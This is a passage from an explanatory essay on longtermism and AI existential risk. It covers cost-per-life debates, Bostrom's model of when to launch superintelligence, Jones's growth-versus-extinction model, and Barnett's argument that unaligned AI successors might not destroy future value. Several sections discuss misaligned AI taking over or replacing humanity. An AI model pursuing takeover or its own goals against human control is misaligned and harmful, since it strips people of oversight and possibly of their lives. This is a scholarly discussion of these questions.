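| 1 in 10 million | 800 | $3.2 million | 1 billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | $32 | 10,000 |

Both estimates of lives saved are proportional to the reduction in risk, but the one that includes future people is more than a million times higher. A longtermist who accepts the arithmetic could pay $40 million to reduce the risk of extinction by one chance in a trillion, while the aid worker would pay $32. If AI turned out to be much safer than Ord thinks, the same work would usually prevent fewer expected deaths, and the aid worker would have good reason to go back to bednets.

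Some people who work on existential risk share this worry about very small probabilities. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky writes that he is convinced of the importance of risks from advanced AI mostly because he thinks they are very large and very neglected. He is less sure that we should work on such risks if they are very small, and he has mixed feelings about whether creating a good life is as valuable as preventing an early death.

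### The dispute over whether longtermism is needed

Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, complained that people worried about AI were making their case in a roundabout way. He said they began by asking whether a descendant in the year 30,000 mattered as much as you do, when they could have said that AI might kill you and everyone you know. He cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of world-transforming AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

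Alexander accepted that the two approaches could disagree in principle. Suppose we can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1 per cent chance of a war that kills all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, and someone who ignores later generations has no preference. A longtermist would remove the risk of war. But Alexander thought choices like this hardly ever came up. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world saves about 7,000 living people in expectation, and global health charities could save as many for $30 million. He expected that $30 million spent on existential risk could achieve a good deal more than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world.

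Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, doubted this and compared the costs of saving a life that someone is living now. The figure for animal welfare converts benefits to animals into human lives:

| Cause | Cost per life, or the equivalent |
|---|---|
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing an engineered pandemic | $1,000 |
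| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 |

AI comes first in the table, but its cost per life saved depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. Lifland assumes that the risk is 10 per cent, and that $100 million a year for 30 years would remove a hundredth of it. That would save eight million lives for $3 billion, or $375 each. If the risk were 1 per cent and the money removed the same share, each life would cost $3,750, slightly less than with bednets. At 0.5 per cent it would cost $7,500. The figure for pandemics has even less support, because a published estimate, presented as conservative, implied a cost of about $104,000 per life, and Lifland's guess is a hundred times more favourable. He regards these causes as roughly equal if future people don't count, since any of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

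Commenters on his post raised two further problems. The first is that nearly everyone alive today will have died of something else within a century, so an estimate that counts eight billion present lives for the whole century is too high. The second is that returns diminish. One commenter guessed that the first billion dollars would be very cost-effective, but that after tens of billions the next dollar might do only a tenth or a hundredth as much. If that applied to Lifland's figure of $375, saving a life would cost between $3,750 and $37,500, and bednets would probably be the better choice. The same commenter thought that putting extinction first probably required valuing future generations at ten to a hundred times as much as the present one, which is a lot of concern for the future but far less than counting all 10¹⁶ future people in full.

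Alexander objected that rough estimates like these can't settle how a movement should spend its money. He also admitted that his view rested on an intuition that human extinction would be extra bad, even compared with billions of deaths. Lifland pointed out that the original post hadn't mentioned this intuition. The addition matters because the intuition goes beyond concern for people alive now, even if it rests on reasons like Scheffler's or Frick's rather than on the welfare of people who would never be born.

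So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. If the risk is close to the survey estimates, concern for living people can justify much more work on AI than governments were paying for when Alexander wrote. But Lifland has the stronger argument about whether that concern puts AI work ahead of every other way of helping people.

William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, worried that concern for people alive now and concern for the long-term future might later support different actions. People who worked on AI only because it might soon kill them would have no reason to stay if progress slowed and the danger receded. They might also overlook outcomes in which everyone survives but AI makes bad values permanent. He compared this to telling people to eat less meat for their health. They might replace beef with chicken, which would be worse for animals because it takes many more chickens than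 cows to provide the same amount of meat.

### Backing a policy and giving up a career

Alexander's appeal to "you and everyone you know" gives people a reason to want governments to act, but it gives hardly anyone a selfish reason to work on the problem. Suppose a researcher's whole career lowers the risk of extinction by one chance in a million. That saves 8,000 people alive today in expectation, and saving that many with bednets would cost $32 million. Her own chance of survival also rises by one in a million, which is worth $10 to her at $10 million per life. If she values ten relatives and friends as much as herself, the total is $110. Nobody who cared only about these people would give up a more enjoyable or better-paid career for $110.

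A policy is different because everyone contributes to it. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost each American about $1,200 over ten years and give each a reduction in risk worth nearly $2,000, even on the cautious assumptions. An egoist should therefore hope that the government adopts it, though he would do better if everyone else paid and he didn't.

Shulman and Thornley conclude that many people would benefit from a safer world, but that it is in few people's interest to work for one. They expect politicians to gain little from raising the subject either, because most voters don't know about the risks. They therefore look to people who will raise it for the sake of others, at some sacrifice to themselves. They think longtermists are well suited to this, but the aid worker would do just as well, since saving an expected 8,000 lives is a good use of a career even if nobody born later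 counts.

AI companies have a similar problem. Jones told Gilson that each company can reason that it should stay in the race because its rivals will carry on whatever it does, and it may be safer than they are. If they all reason like this, each company may put its own staff in more danger than any of them would choose. Selfishness can therefore justify a tax or a treaty, even though selfish people would never organise one. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI companies use, which could pay for safety research.

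### What public appeals ask people to care about

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very direct appeal to the interests of living people, and it doesn't depend on concern for anyone not yet born. Nor does it depend on a small probability, since a person who believes it will think her own death close to certain if someone builds the AI in question. Jones told Gilson that you don't have to believe the risk is 90 per cent to want to do something about it. He thinks 1 per cent is enough, although on the corrected version of his model that depends on how much safety the money buys.

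A paper's title is weak evidence of why it was written, and people who would mourn the loss of the whole human future might still choose to talk about death because they think more readers will listen. MacAskill wasn't sure that more would. In his reply to Alexander, he described tests of different messages on educated members of the American public. The three most successful were a warning about threats to humanity's "long-term future", a statement that our children or grandchildren could well face such a threat, and a call for a good future for "the children of their children". When the researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, AI came last. Those tests are from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot, and the answers might be quite different now.

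The second of these messages appeals to love of one's family, and it would move many people who have no interest in the distant future. But readers who think about their children's survival will probably also consider how AI could benefit them. MacAskill expected some people who weren't longtermists to decide that aligned AI might let them live forever, that the danger was small by comparison, and that developers should go faster.

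## When the interests of people alive now favour taking the AI risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose early work on existential risk helped to found longtermism, has worked out when people who care only about their own generation would be right to want faster AI development. His *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now and examines when launching a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, would be best for them.

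Yudkowsky and Soares warn in the title of their book that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if *nobody* builds one. Disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 people every day, and a superintelligence that did what we wanted might prevent most of those deaths. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares us instead to a patient with advanced heart disease, who might die in surgery but has only months to live without it.

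### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that constant rate, people would live for about 1,400 years on average.

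Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97 per cent. At a risk of 90 per cent, for example, a person has one chance in ten of living 1,400 years, or 140 years in expectation. If superintelligence couldn't stop ageing and people had only 60 years left after a successful launch, the risk would have to be below 33 per cent.

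The general condition also allows for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the annual risk of death before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ is the annual risk after a successful one (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it. The formula gives these limits on the risk:

| A year of life after the launch | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
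|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 97.1% | 33% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 67% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93% |

### Waiting for a safer launch

We could also wait while researchers make the AI safer. Bostrom supposes that the risk falls by the same proportion each year, at a continuous rate r. Waiting costs lives too, because people go on dying of other causes. His formula for the best date implies that people alive now should wait until the risk has fallen to:

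(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, r is about 0.051 and the answer is 32 per cent. So if the risk is 50 per cent today, they should wait about nine years and then accept almost a one in three chance that everyone dies. That gives them a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 if the launch happens at once. Other starting points give other delays, calculated here from the same formula:

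| Fall in the risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays are justified when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short delay is enough.

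However, the constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. At 2.5 per cent a year, nearly 200 million of the eight billion people alive now would die in the first year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent, because so many people are young. At the lower rate, if the risk of launching falls by 5 per cent a year, people alive now do better to wait as long as the risk is above about 12 per cent, not 32. That threshold would rise as they grew older and more of them died each year.

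### Discounting, better lives and dislike of gambling

Bostrom then adds pure time preference, a better quality of life and a dislike of gambling with one's life. The next table applies his formulas to one example, in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year:

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 9 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 15 years | 23% |
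| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6 years | 37% |
| The same discount, and life after launch is ten times as good | 5 months | 49% |
| The same discount, life twice as good, and people dislike gambling with their years | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting favours a later launch because most of the years people might gain are centuries away, while the years they might lose are close. The prospect of a better life after the launch favours an earlier date, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example would wait if the risk were above 52 per cent, because a safer launch would give them a better chance of reaching it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch instead, because it makes the better life worth less the later it starts.

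The last row reflects that most people would turn down a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, on which ten times as many years are worth only about five and a half times as much. This lowers the risk people would accept, but in this example they would still accept a 31 per cent risk of extinction.

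### Who gains from an early launch

The best launch date for the average person won't suit everybody. Suppose again that the risk falls by 5 per cent a year, and that all years count equally. On Bostrom's formula, a patient with five years to live should want a launch once the risk is below 79 per cent, while a child with 70 years left should want to wait until it falls to 21 per cent. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable.

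Many altruists think that benefits to the worse off matter more. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, because the old and the sick are among the worse off and can't wait for better odds. He also considers a view that would make it later, on which people who have lived about 70 years have had a full life and gain little from living longer. A launch would then offer the old little, while the young could lose most of the life they are due.

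Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which a superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it didn't measure how much they would value another thousand years.

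A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out, so concern for relatives makes little difference overall.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

So far safety has improved at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects it to improve fastest just after developers have built a superintelligence and before they release it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He thinks the gains might be very rapid for weeks or months and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, people alive now do best if developers build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

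Tests during the pause would help people decide when to end it. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone passes four tests out of five, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The best plan is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

Bostrom doesn't treat these results as policy advice. A government might impose a pause too early, or exempt the armed forces and so push AI work into military programmes. A temporary ban might become permanent. He finds it more attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, although he thinks that lead is currently only a few months.

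In the online discussion of the paper, he said that he doesn't regard the person-affecting stance as correct, or as the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view that combines several moral outlooks, so it is useful to know what it implies. He also said that the first model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 per cent, not that a risk that high is acceptable.

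### Adding the people who would come later

Future generations have no place in these calculations. The extension below, which includes them, is the reference's own arithmetic and not Bostrom's. Suppose that humanity will survive if nobody launches a superintelligence, and that the lives of future people are worth F life-years for each person alive today. A failed launch loses those years as well, so launching now is better than never launching only if:

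(1 − x)(1,400 + F) > 40 + F

This is the same as x < 1,360/(1,400 + F). If each future person lives for 80 years and counts as much as anyone alive today, the limits are:

| Future people | F, in life-years per living person | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 97% |
| 140 billion | 1,400 | 49% |
| 10¹³ | 100,000 | 1.3% |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 million | 0.14% |
| 10¹⁶ | 100 million | 0.0014% |

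F can also represent a larger future whose people are each given less weight. Someone who gives each of 10¹⁴ future people a thousandth of the weight of a living person has an F of 1,000, and would accept a risk of up to 57 per cent. Someone slightly concerned for later generations might therefore still accept a very dangerous launch, while someone who gave them full weight would accept only a very safe one.

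The extension leaves out anything superintelligence might do for later generations. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that something else will end humanity, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. When F is 100,000, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 1.3 to about 21 per cent. Someone who cares mostly about the long-term future should compare the risk from the launch with the risks it would remove. The 1,400-year lives hardly affect her answer.

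Someone who cared only about the survival of later generations would also choose a different launch date from people alive now. Take the example in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and suppose that other dangers have a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity each year. She would wait about 64 years, until the risk of launching was below 2 per cent. People alive now would prefer a launch after nine years. With Bostrom's death rate, four-fifths of them would have died by the later date.

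One commenter made a less extreme assumption, that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the same example, they would then wait about 22 years instead of nine before launch, which would halve the risk of extinction from 32 to 16 per cent.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that on an impersonal view even a very long delay can be worth it if it lowers existential risk. For example, if humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would use up 1 per cent of that time. That loss would be about equal to the gain from lowering the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. For people alive now, a delay of ten million years is no better than a permanent ban. The papers of 2003 and 2026 can both be right, because each gives the best date for a different group of people.

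### Risking extinction for economic growth

Besides longer lives, AI might bring people alive now faster economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction that growth would justify. He takes the risk as given and asks how long we should run the AI, whereas his spending rule was about paying to make AI safer.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent each year we run it, but each of those years carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones shows that we should stop when a year of life becomes worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's annual consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less use for another dollar.

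How soon it reaches ten depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the same quantity as η in Ramsey's formula). If γ is 1, we should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, we should run it for only four and a half years, which would raise consumption by 57 per cent and carry a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk is five, which is already below six, so we shouldn't run the AI at all.

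In a second model, Jones looks for the largest one-off risk worth taking in exchange for permanent benefits:

| Benefit from AI | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year, and the death rate halves | 29% | 26.5% |

Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies a much larger risk than infinite wealth does. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on life extension, because people who can already afford most of what they want have little reason to risk their lives to become richer.

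Jones also examines the effect of discounting the future less. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, as a longtermist would expect. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent. He gives a simpler example in which the number of births each year is fixed. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, so a total utilitarian would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 per cent.

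Giving more weight to the future therefore doesn't always favour caution. But Jones's result holds only if people would *never* live longer without AI. If ordinary medicine could double lifespans within 300 years, AI would bring the benefit forward by 300 years at most, while extinction would also destroy everything that came afterwards. A longtermist would then find a 50 per cent risk absurd.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, makes Jones's first model more realistic by letting the economy grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. In the case where this matters most, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. He also finds that a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk by 5 or 10 per cent does more harm than good in most of his cases, because it delays growth. In August 2025 he reported an error in his calculations of the best length of pause. With the corrected code, pausing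 is the better choice in more cases.

### A chance of extinction or certain deaths

Jones points out that in his model, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people feel differently about the two.

One commenter used the same equivalence against Bostrom, who says in a footnote that we could take the risk to be the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Suppose someone offered to give 3 per cent of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97 per cent. Nearly everyone would be horrified by this offer, yet in the first model it is equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the chance of extinction is worse, because the offer leaves 240 million survivors who can have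 descendants.

Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. He added that some people object to very unequal outcomes, even when everyone had an equal chance beforehand. Both replies seem right, but the second favours risking extinction over killing a random part of the population, because extinction treats everyone alike. Neither reply gives weight to the descendants of the 240 million, and giving them weight would require going beyond the person-affecting view.

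Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. People in the fourteenth century might have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and we would probably not exist. Someone who counts only the interests of existing people can consistently reply that we would not have been there to mind, but few of us would be content for our ancestors to have acted on that reasoning.

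The same commenter compared the person-affecting stance to a sociopath's, which is unfair. An altruist who counts only people alive now still cares about eight billion people, and she might want an early launch because she can't bear how many die each day.

### Consent and what people want

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He concedes that requiring unanimity may be too strict, since it would amount to a permanent ban. He says Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent at all, and that this suggests an elitist attitude.

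A commenter made a similar point, and Bostrom replied that an analysis of the options can help a patient without taking the decision away from her. He thinks we can likewise work out how different launch dates would affect people's interests without settling who should choose. That is an adequate defence of the analysis, but a launch would need a stronger justification than a favourable estimate of life expectancy, because nobody could opt out of it as a patient can refuse an operation. A majority vote might not provide that justification, since the child who wants to wait until the risk is 21 per cent could lose to older voters who would accept a much higher one.

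Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts how well people's lives go and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that the average person would find it bizarre to accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, although the surveys described earlier suggest that most people object to extinction. Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences, but he told a commenter that the wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he has left for possible future work.

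Häggström doesn't think a disclaimer is enough. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to argue for speed and then, if challenged, say he was only exploring one view. He also faults Bostrom for publishing this analysis first, because the other analysis may come too late. That seems a reasonable complaint about emphasis, because a reader who remembers the comparison with surgery could easily forget whose interests it leaves out. But it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong about the people it includes.

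### Whether everyone would get 1,400 years

The high limits on risk depend on a treatment that doesn't exist, and on everyone getting it. Several commenters doubted that everyone would. If only one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the highest risk worth taking in the first model would fall from 97 to 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, it would fall to 25 per cent, and nearly all the benefit would go to people who were probably already rich or powerful.

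Failure might also be worse than death. For example, a group that controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such an outcome were bad enough to cancel out the value of 1,400 good years, the limit would be 49 per cent.

Other commenters suggested that ordinary medicine or less capable AI might also extend life, without superintelligence. Bostrom thinks that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of us would still be alive. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Even a moderate chance of one would be a reason for people alive now to wait longer and spend more on research into ageing.

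### A selfish interest in the year 3000

If the launch succeeded, the careful egoist from the first section would have to plan much further ahead. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a constant risk of death, he would have about an even chance of being alive in a thousand years, and about a 3 per cent chance of living until the year 7000. He would have a selfish reason to care whether buried waste would leak by then. He would therefore be concerned about the long-term future, as this reference defines it, without caring about other people's welfare.

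The egoist would also have a strong interest in preventing extinction. Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years accounts only for the dangers that kill healthy young people now. If other catastrophes had one chance in a thousand of killing everyone each year, the egoist's life expectancy would fall below 600 years. That risk would be more likely to kill him than anything else, although he could almost ignore it when he had only 40 years left.

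This interest nearly disappears if he is impatient. At a discount of 3 per cent a year, his 1,400 years are worth only about 33 undiscounted years to him, and he has almost no reason to care about the year 3000. He might also feel no closer to someone with his name in a thousand years than to a stranger.

Even a patient egoist has little reason to care what happens after the year 12,000, because he has only about one chance in 1,200 of living that long. He needs other people for company and perhaps for their work, but he would lose nothing if the same few million people lived on with him and nobody had any more children.

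## When concern for welfare does not favour human survival

For an altruist who gives every future life full weight, the number of future people is a reason to favour human survival only if the future contains more good than bad, both for them and for the animals and other minds they affect. That reason could be very strong, since even the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people is more than ten thousand times the number alive today. But its strength also depends on who would exist in our place. If AI systems replaced humanity and lived just as happily, an impartial altruist would have to explain why this was a loss.

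### Giving suffering more weight than happiness

Karl Popper wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain. Taken literally, this leads to negative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how little suffering they contain. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that a negative utilitarian ought to approve of a weapon that killed everybody instantly and painlessly, since anyone left alive would suffer at some point. Mogensen points out that animals would go on suffering after humans were gone, so the weapon in Smart's objection would have to destroy every creature that can feel.

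Few philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously today, and Popper himself disowned this reading of his remark. But much milder views can also count against survival. Suppose the future holds 1,000 lives, 900 of them at a welfare level of +5 and 100 at −20. The figures are invented:

| View | Value of this future, if extinction counts as 0 |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | +2,500 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism, with a critical level of 3 | −500 |
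| Bad lives count three times as much as good ones | −1,500 |
| Negative utilitarianism | −2,000 or worse |

Critical-level utilitarians think a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive level. Many adopt this view to avoid the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 3, each happy person in the example adds 2 and each miserable person subtracts 23. So although nine people in ten have good lives, only the first view in the table favours survival.

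David Benatar goes further and argues that it is always worse for a person to be born. He thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. He concludes that any life with some pain in it is worse than never existing, whatever pleasures it contains.

Mogensen answers with two possible lives for a man called Csaba. In one, his welfare is 1 in each of two periods and he never suffers. Benatar accepts that this life would be no worse for Csaba than not being born. In the other, his welfare is 5 in the first period and −1 in the second. The second life seems better for him than the first, so it can't be worse than not being born. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to deny that a little pain is ever worth bearing for greater happiness.

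The essay *Against longtermism* is more moderate. It denies that one person's happiness always offsets another's suffering, and suggests that effective altruists assume survival is good because they tend to be well off and enjoy their own lives. That may explain some of their confidence, but enjoying life is clearly not limited to the well off. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84 per cent of people said they were very or quite happy, and the share who said they were very happy was highest in Mexico and Uzbekistan. These figures may be too high, because people may exaggerate their happiness to researchers and those with the worst lives are probably the hardest to survey.

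Present happiness is also limited evidence about the next million years. Parfit believed that our descendants might make the future very good, but Mogensen points out that this is far from certain. Without humans, suffering on Earth would be limited, because the brightening Sun will boil the seas in one or two billion years. Humans could spread suffering to other planets, where it could continue for much longer. They could also spread happiness, so an altruist who goes by expected value needs to know which is likelier to predominate. An altruist who is especially averse to terrible outcomes might prefer an Earth without humans even if she expects more happiness than suffering.

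These are all judgements about which outcome is better. A person who thinks extinction would be better than survival can still hold that nobody may kill anyone to bring it about.

### What human survival means for animals

American farmers raised nearly nine billion broiler chickens in 2007. The birds are so top-heavy that they spend most of the day lying down, often in dirty litter, and many develop sores. If humans died out, this would stop. The philosopher Todd May argues that because we torment so many animals, and will probably torment more, we should take seriously the idea that our extinction would be desirable.

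The strength of this argument depends partly on how bad the animals' lives are. Mogensen reports that F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk think broilers have short, dull lives but don't suffer on a large scale. The birds have plenty of food and water, and only about 5 per cent die before slaughter. Other writers think broilers have the worst lives of any farm animal.

Someone could also argue that the best human lives outweigh any number of lives like these. Mogensen describes a version of total utilitarianism that gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding and creativity, and one for lower goods such as comfort. We add up each score separately, compare the totals for the higher goods first, and look at the lower goods only if those totals are equal. Suppose a person scores (1, 0) and each of m chickens scores (0, −1). Together they score:

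(1, 0) + m × (0, −1) = (1, −m)

An empty world scores (0, 0). The world with the person and the chickens is better, however large m is, because 1 is greater than 0.

This view avoids the repugnant conclusion, but one good human life could then justify a trillion chickens whose lives are not worth living, which many altruists will find just as repugnant. It also does not help if severe suffering lowers both scores.

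Whether human survival is good for welfare also depends on how we affect wild animals. The numbers of land vertebrates have fallen by an average of 28 per cent in forty years, largely because of us. If those animals had good lives, their decline is a loss of welfare, and a world without humans might contain more happiness than ours. But many species produce vast numbers of young, almost all of which soon die. If most of these short lives are bad, we have reduced suffering by destroying habitats. On a critical-level view, even lives that are slightly worth living can make the world worse, so our destruction of wildlife would barely count against us, an implication Mogensen calls astonishing.

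The best reply to someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering is that surviving humans could reduce it. Extinction would end animal farming, but so would a change in the law or cheap meat grown without animals. Extinction would also leave wild animals to starve and fall ill for perhaps another billion years, and no other species is likely to help them. Whether humans would help is harder to predict. Most people would rather leave nature alone than reduce the suffering in it, and settlers who took wildlife and farms to other planets would multiply that suffering. Someone who is pessimistic about animals' lives therefore has good reason to try to change how people treat animals, whether or not she wants humanity to survive.

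The same worry applies to artificial minds, which could be far more numerous than animals because software is easy to copy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. For example, we might protect ourselves by confining a system, altering its desires and switching it off if it misbehaves, which we would think monstrous if we did it to a person. If AI systems can suffer, humanity could survive the arrival of advanced AI and still be responsible for more misery than all its farms have caused.

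### What an asteroid destroys and an AI might not

A large enough asteroid impact would kill everyone and leave nobody to build another civilization. Much of the longtermist case for AI safety treats an AI takeover the same way. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes the prevailing approach as avoiding futures of roughly zero value, such as human extinction or takeover by misaligned AI.

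Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, thinks this confuses extinction with replacement. By "unaligned" he means AI systems that don't share human preferences. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A total utilitarian cares how much welfare there is, and not which species has it.
2. AI systems capable of displacing humanity would probably go on to build a civilization of their own.
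3. The members of that civilization might be conscious, or have preferences that matter morally, and so have welfare.
4. We have no strong reason to expect their civilization to contain less welfare than ours would.
5. So a utilitarian can't count human extinction caused by AI as the loss of all future value.

Barnett thinks it would be terrible if AI killed everyone, but not far worse than the deaths from ageing that already await the same billions of people over several decades. He therefore supports alignment work for the sake of people alive now. He is much less sympathetic to delaying AI, because in his view a delay has no clear long-term benefit and would deprive living people of the longer and richer lives that AI might bring. He thinks a delay would probably be bad for them if the risk of extinction is below one in three.

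A great deal depends on the fourth step. Take a project that lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one chance in ten million, with 10¹⁶ future human lives at stake. The table, which is calculated here, shows what the project is worth if the AI civilization would have some fraction of the value of the human one:

| Value of the AI civilization, as a share of the human one | Value of the project, in future human lives |
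|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion |
| 90% | 100 million |
| 99.9% | 1 million |
| 100% | 0 |
| 110% | −100 million |

The first row is the asteroid. If takeover meant death for everyone alive, the project would also save 800 living people in expectation. The future would matter less than those 800 people only if the two civilizations' expected values were within one part in a million of each other. So if Barnett is right about the evidence, the long-term stakes are still enormous, but we don't know whether the project does good or harm.

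### Whether AI successors would have welfare

Barnett expects any sufficiently sophisticated mind to be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in each, it can't be especially rare. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way as a brain. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might enjoy making them, much as people enjoy owning expensive watches.

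One commenter on Barnett's post explained why this might not persuade people who expect disaster. They think of intelligence mainly as the ability to achieve goals, and regard joy, curiosity and friendship as separate features of human minds. Octopuses may show that consciousness can evolve more than once in animals, but a highly intelligent machine might not need it. Such a machine might build a world with factories and spacecraft but nobody to enjoy them. The commenter doubted this view, and nobody has yet shown whether it is right.

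A longtermist might favour humans because they are certainly conscious, while AI systems might have only a 70 per cent chance of being so. That would be a reason to favour humans if everything else were equal, but conscious AI systems might also be happier than us or more numerous. A stronger point in Barnett's favour is that developers will probably build aligned and unaligned systems in much the same way, so if one kind is conscious, the other probably is too. Most of the minds in a human-controlled future might also be artificial, so doubt about AI consciousness would reduce the expected value of both futures. Preferring the aligned future then requires a reason to think humans would use it better.

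Minds that can enjoy things can usually also suffer. Evolution may have produced pain because it is an efficient way to control behaviour. An AI that gave no weight to suffering might for the same reason build workers that felt pain or fear, and it would lack the sympathy that sometimes restrains people. An altruist who would not mourn humanity for its own sake could still dread such a successor, because the world it created might be much worse than an empty planet.

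### What AI successors would want

Even if the AI systems are conscious, how much welfare they produce depends on what they want. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, whom Barnett quotes, thinks people trust AI successors too easily because they imagine them as our children. He suggests they might be more like an automated PepsiCo, spreading through the universe in pursuit of its equivalent of profit.

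Barnett replies that developers train AI on enormous amounts of human writing, so even unaligned systems will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. He also thinks longtermists overrate humans and that AI systems might easily do better. Few of us are total utilitarians, the animals we bring into existence are mostly ones we want to eat, and he expects us to spend most of the wealth from aligned AI on ourselves and our families.

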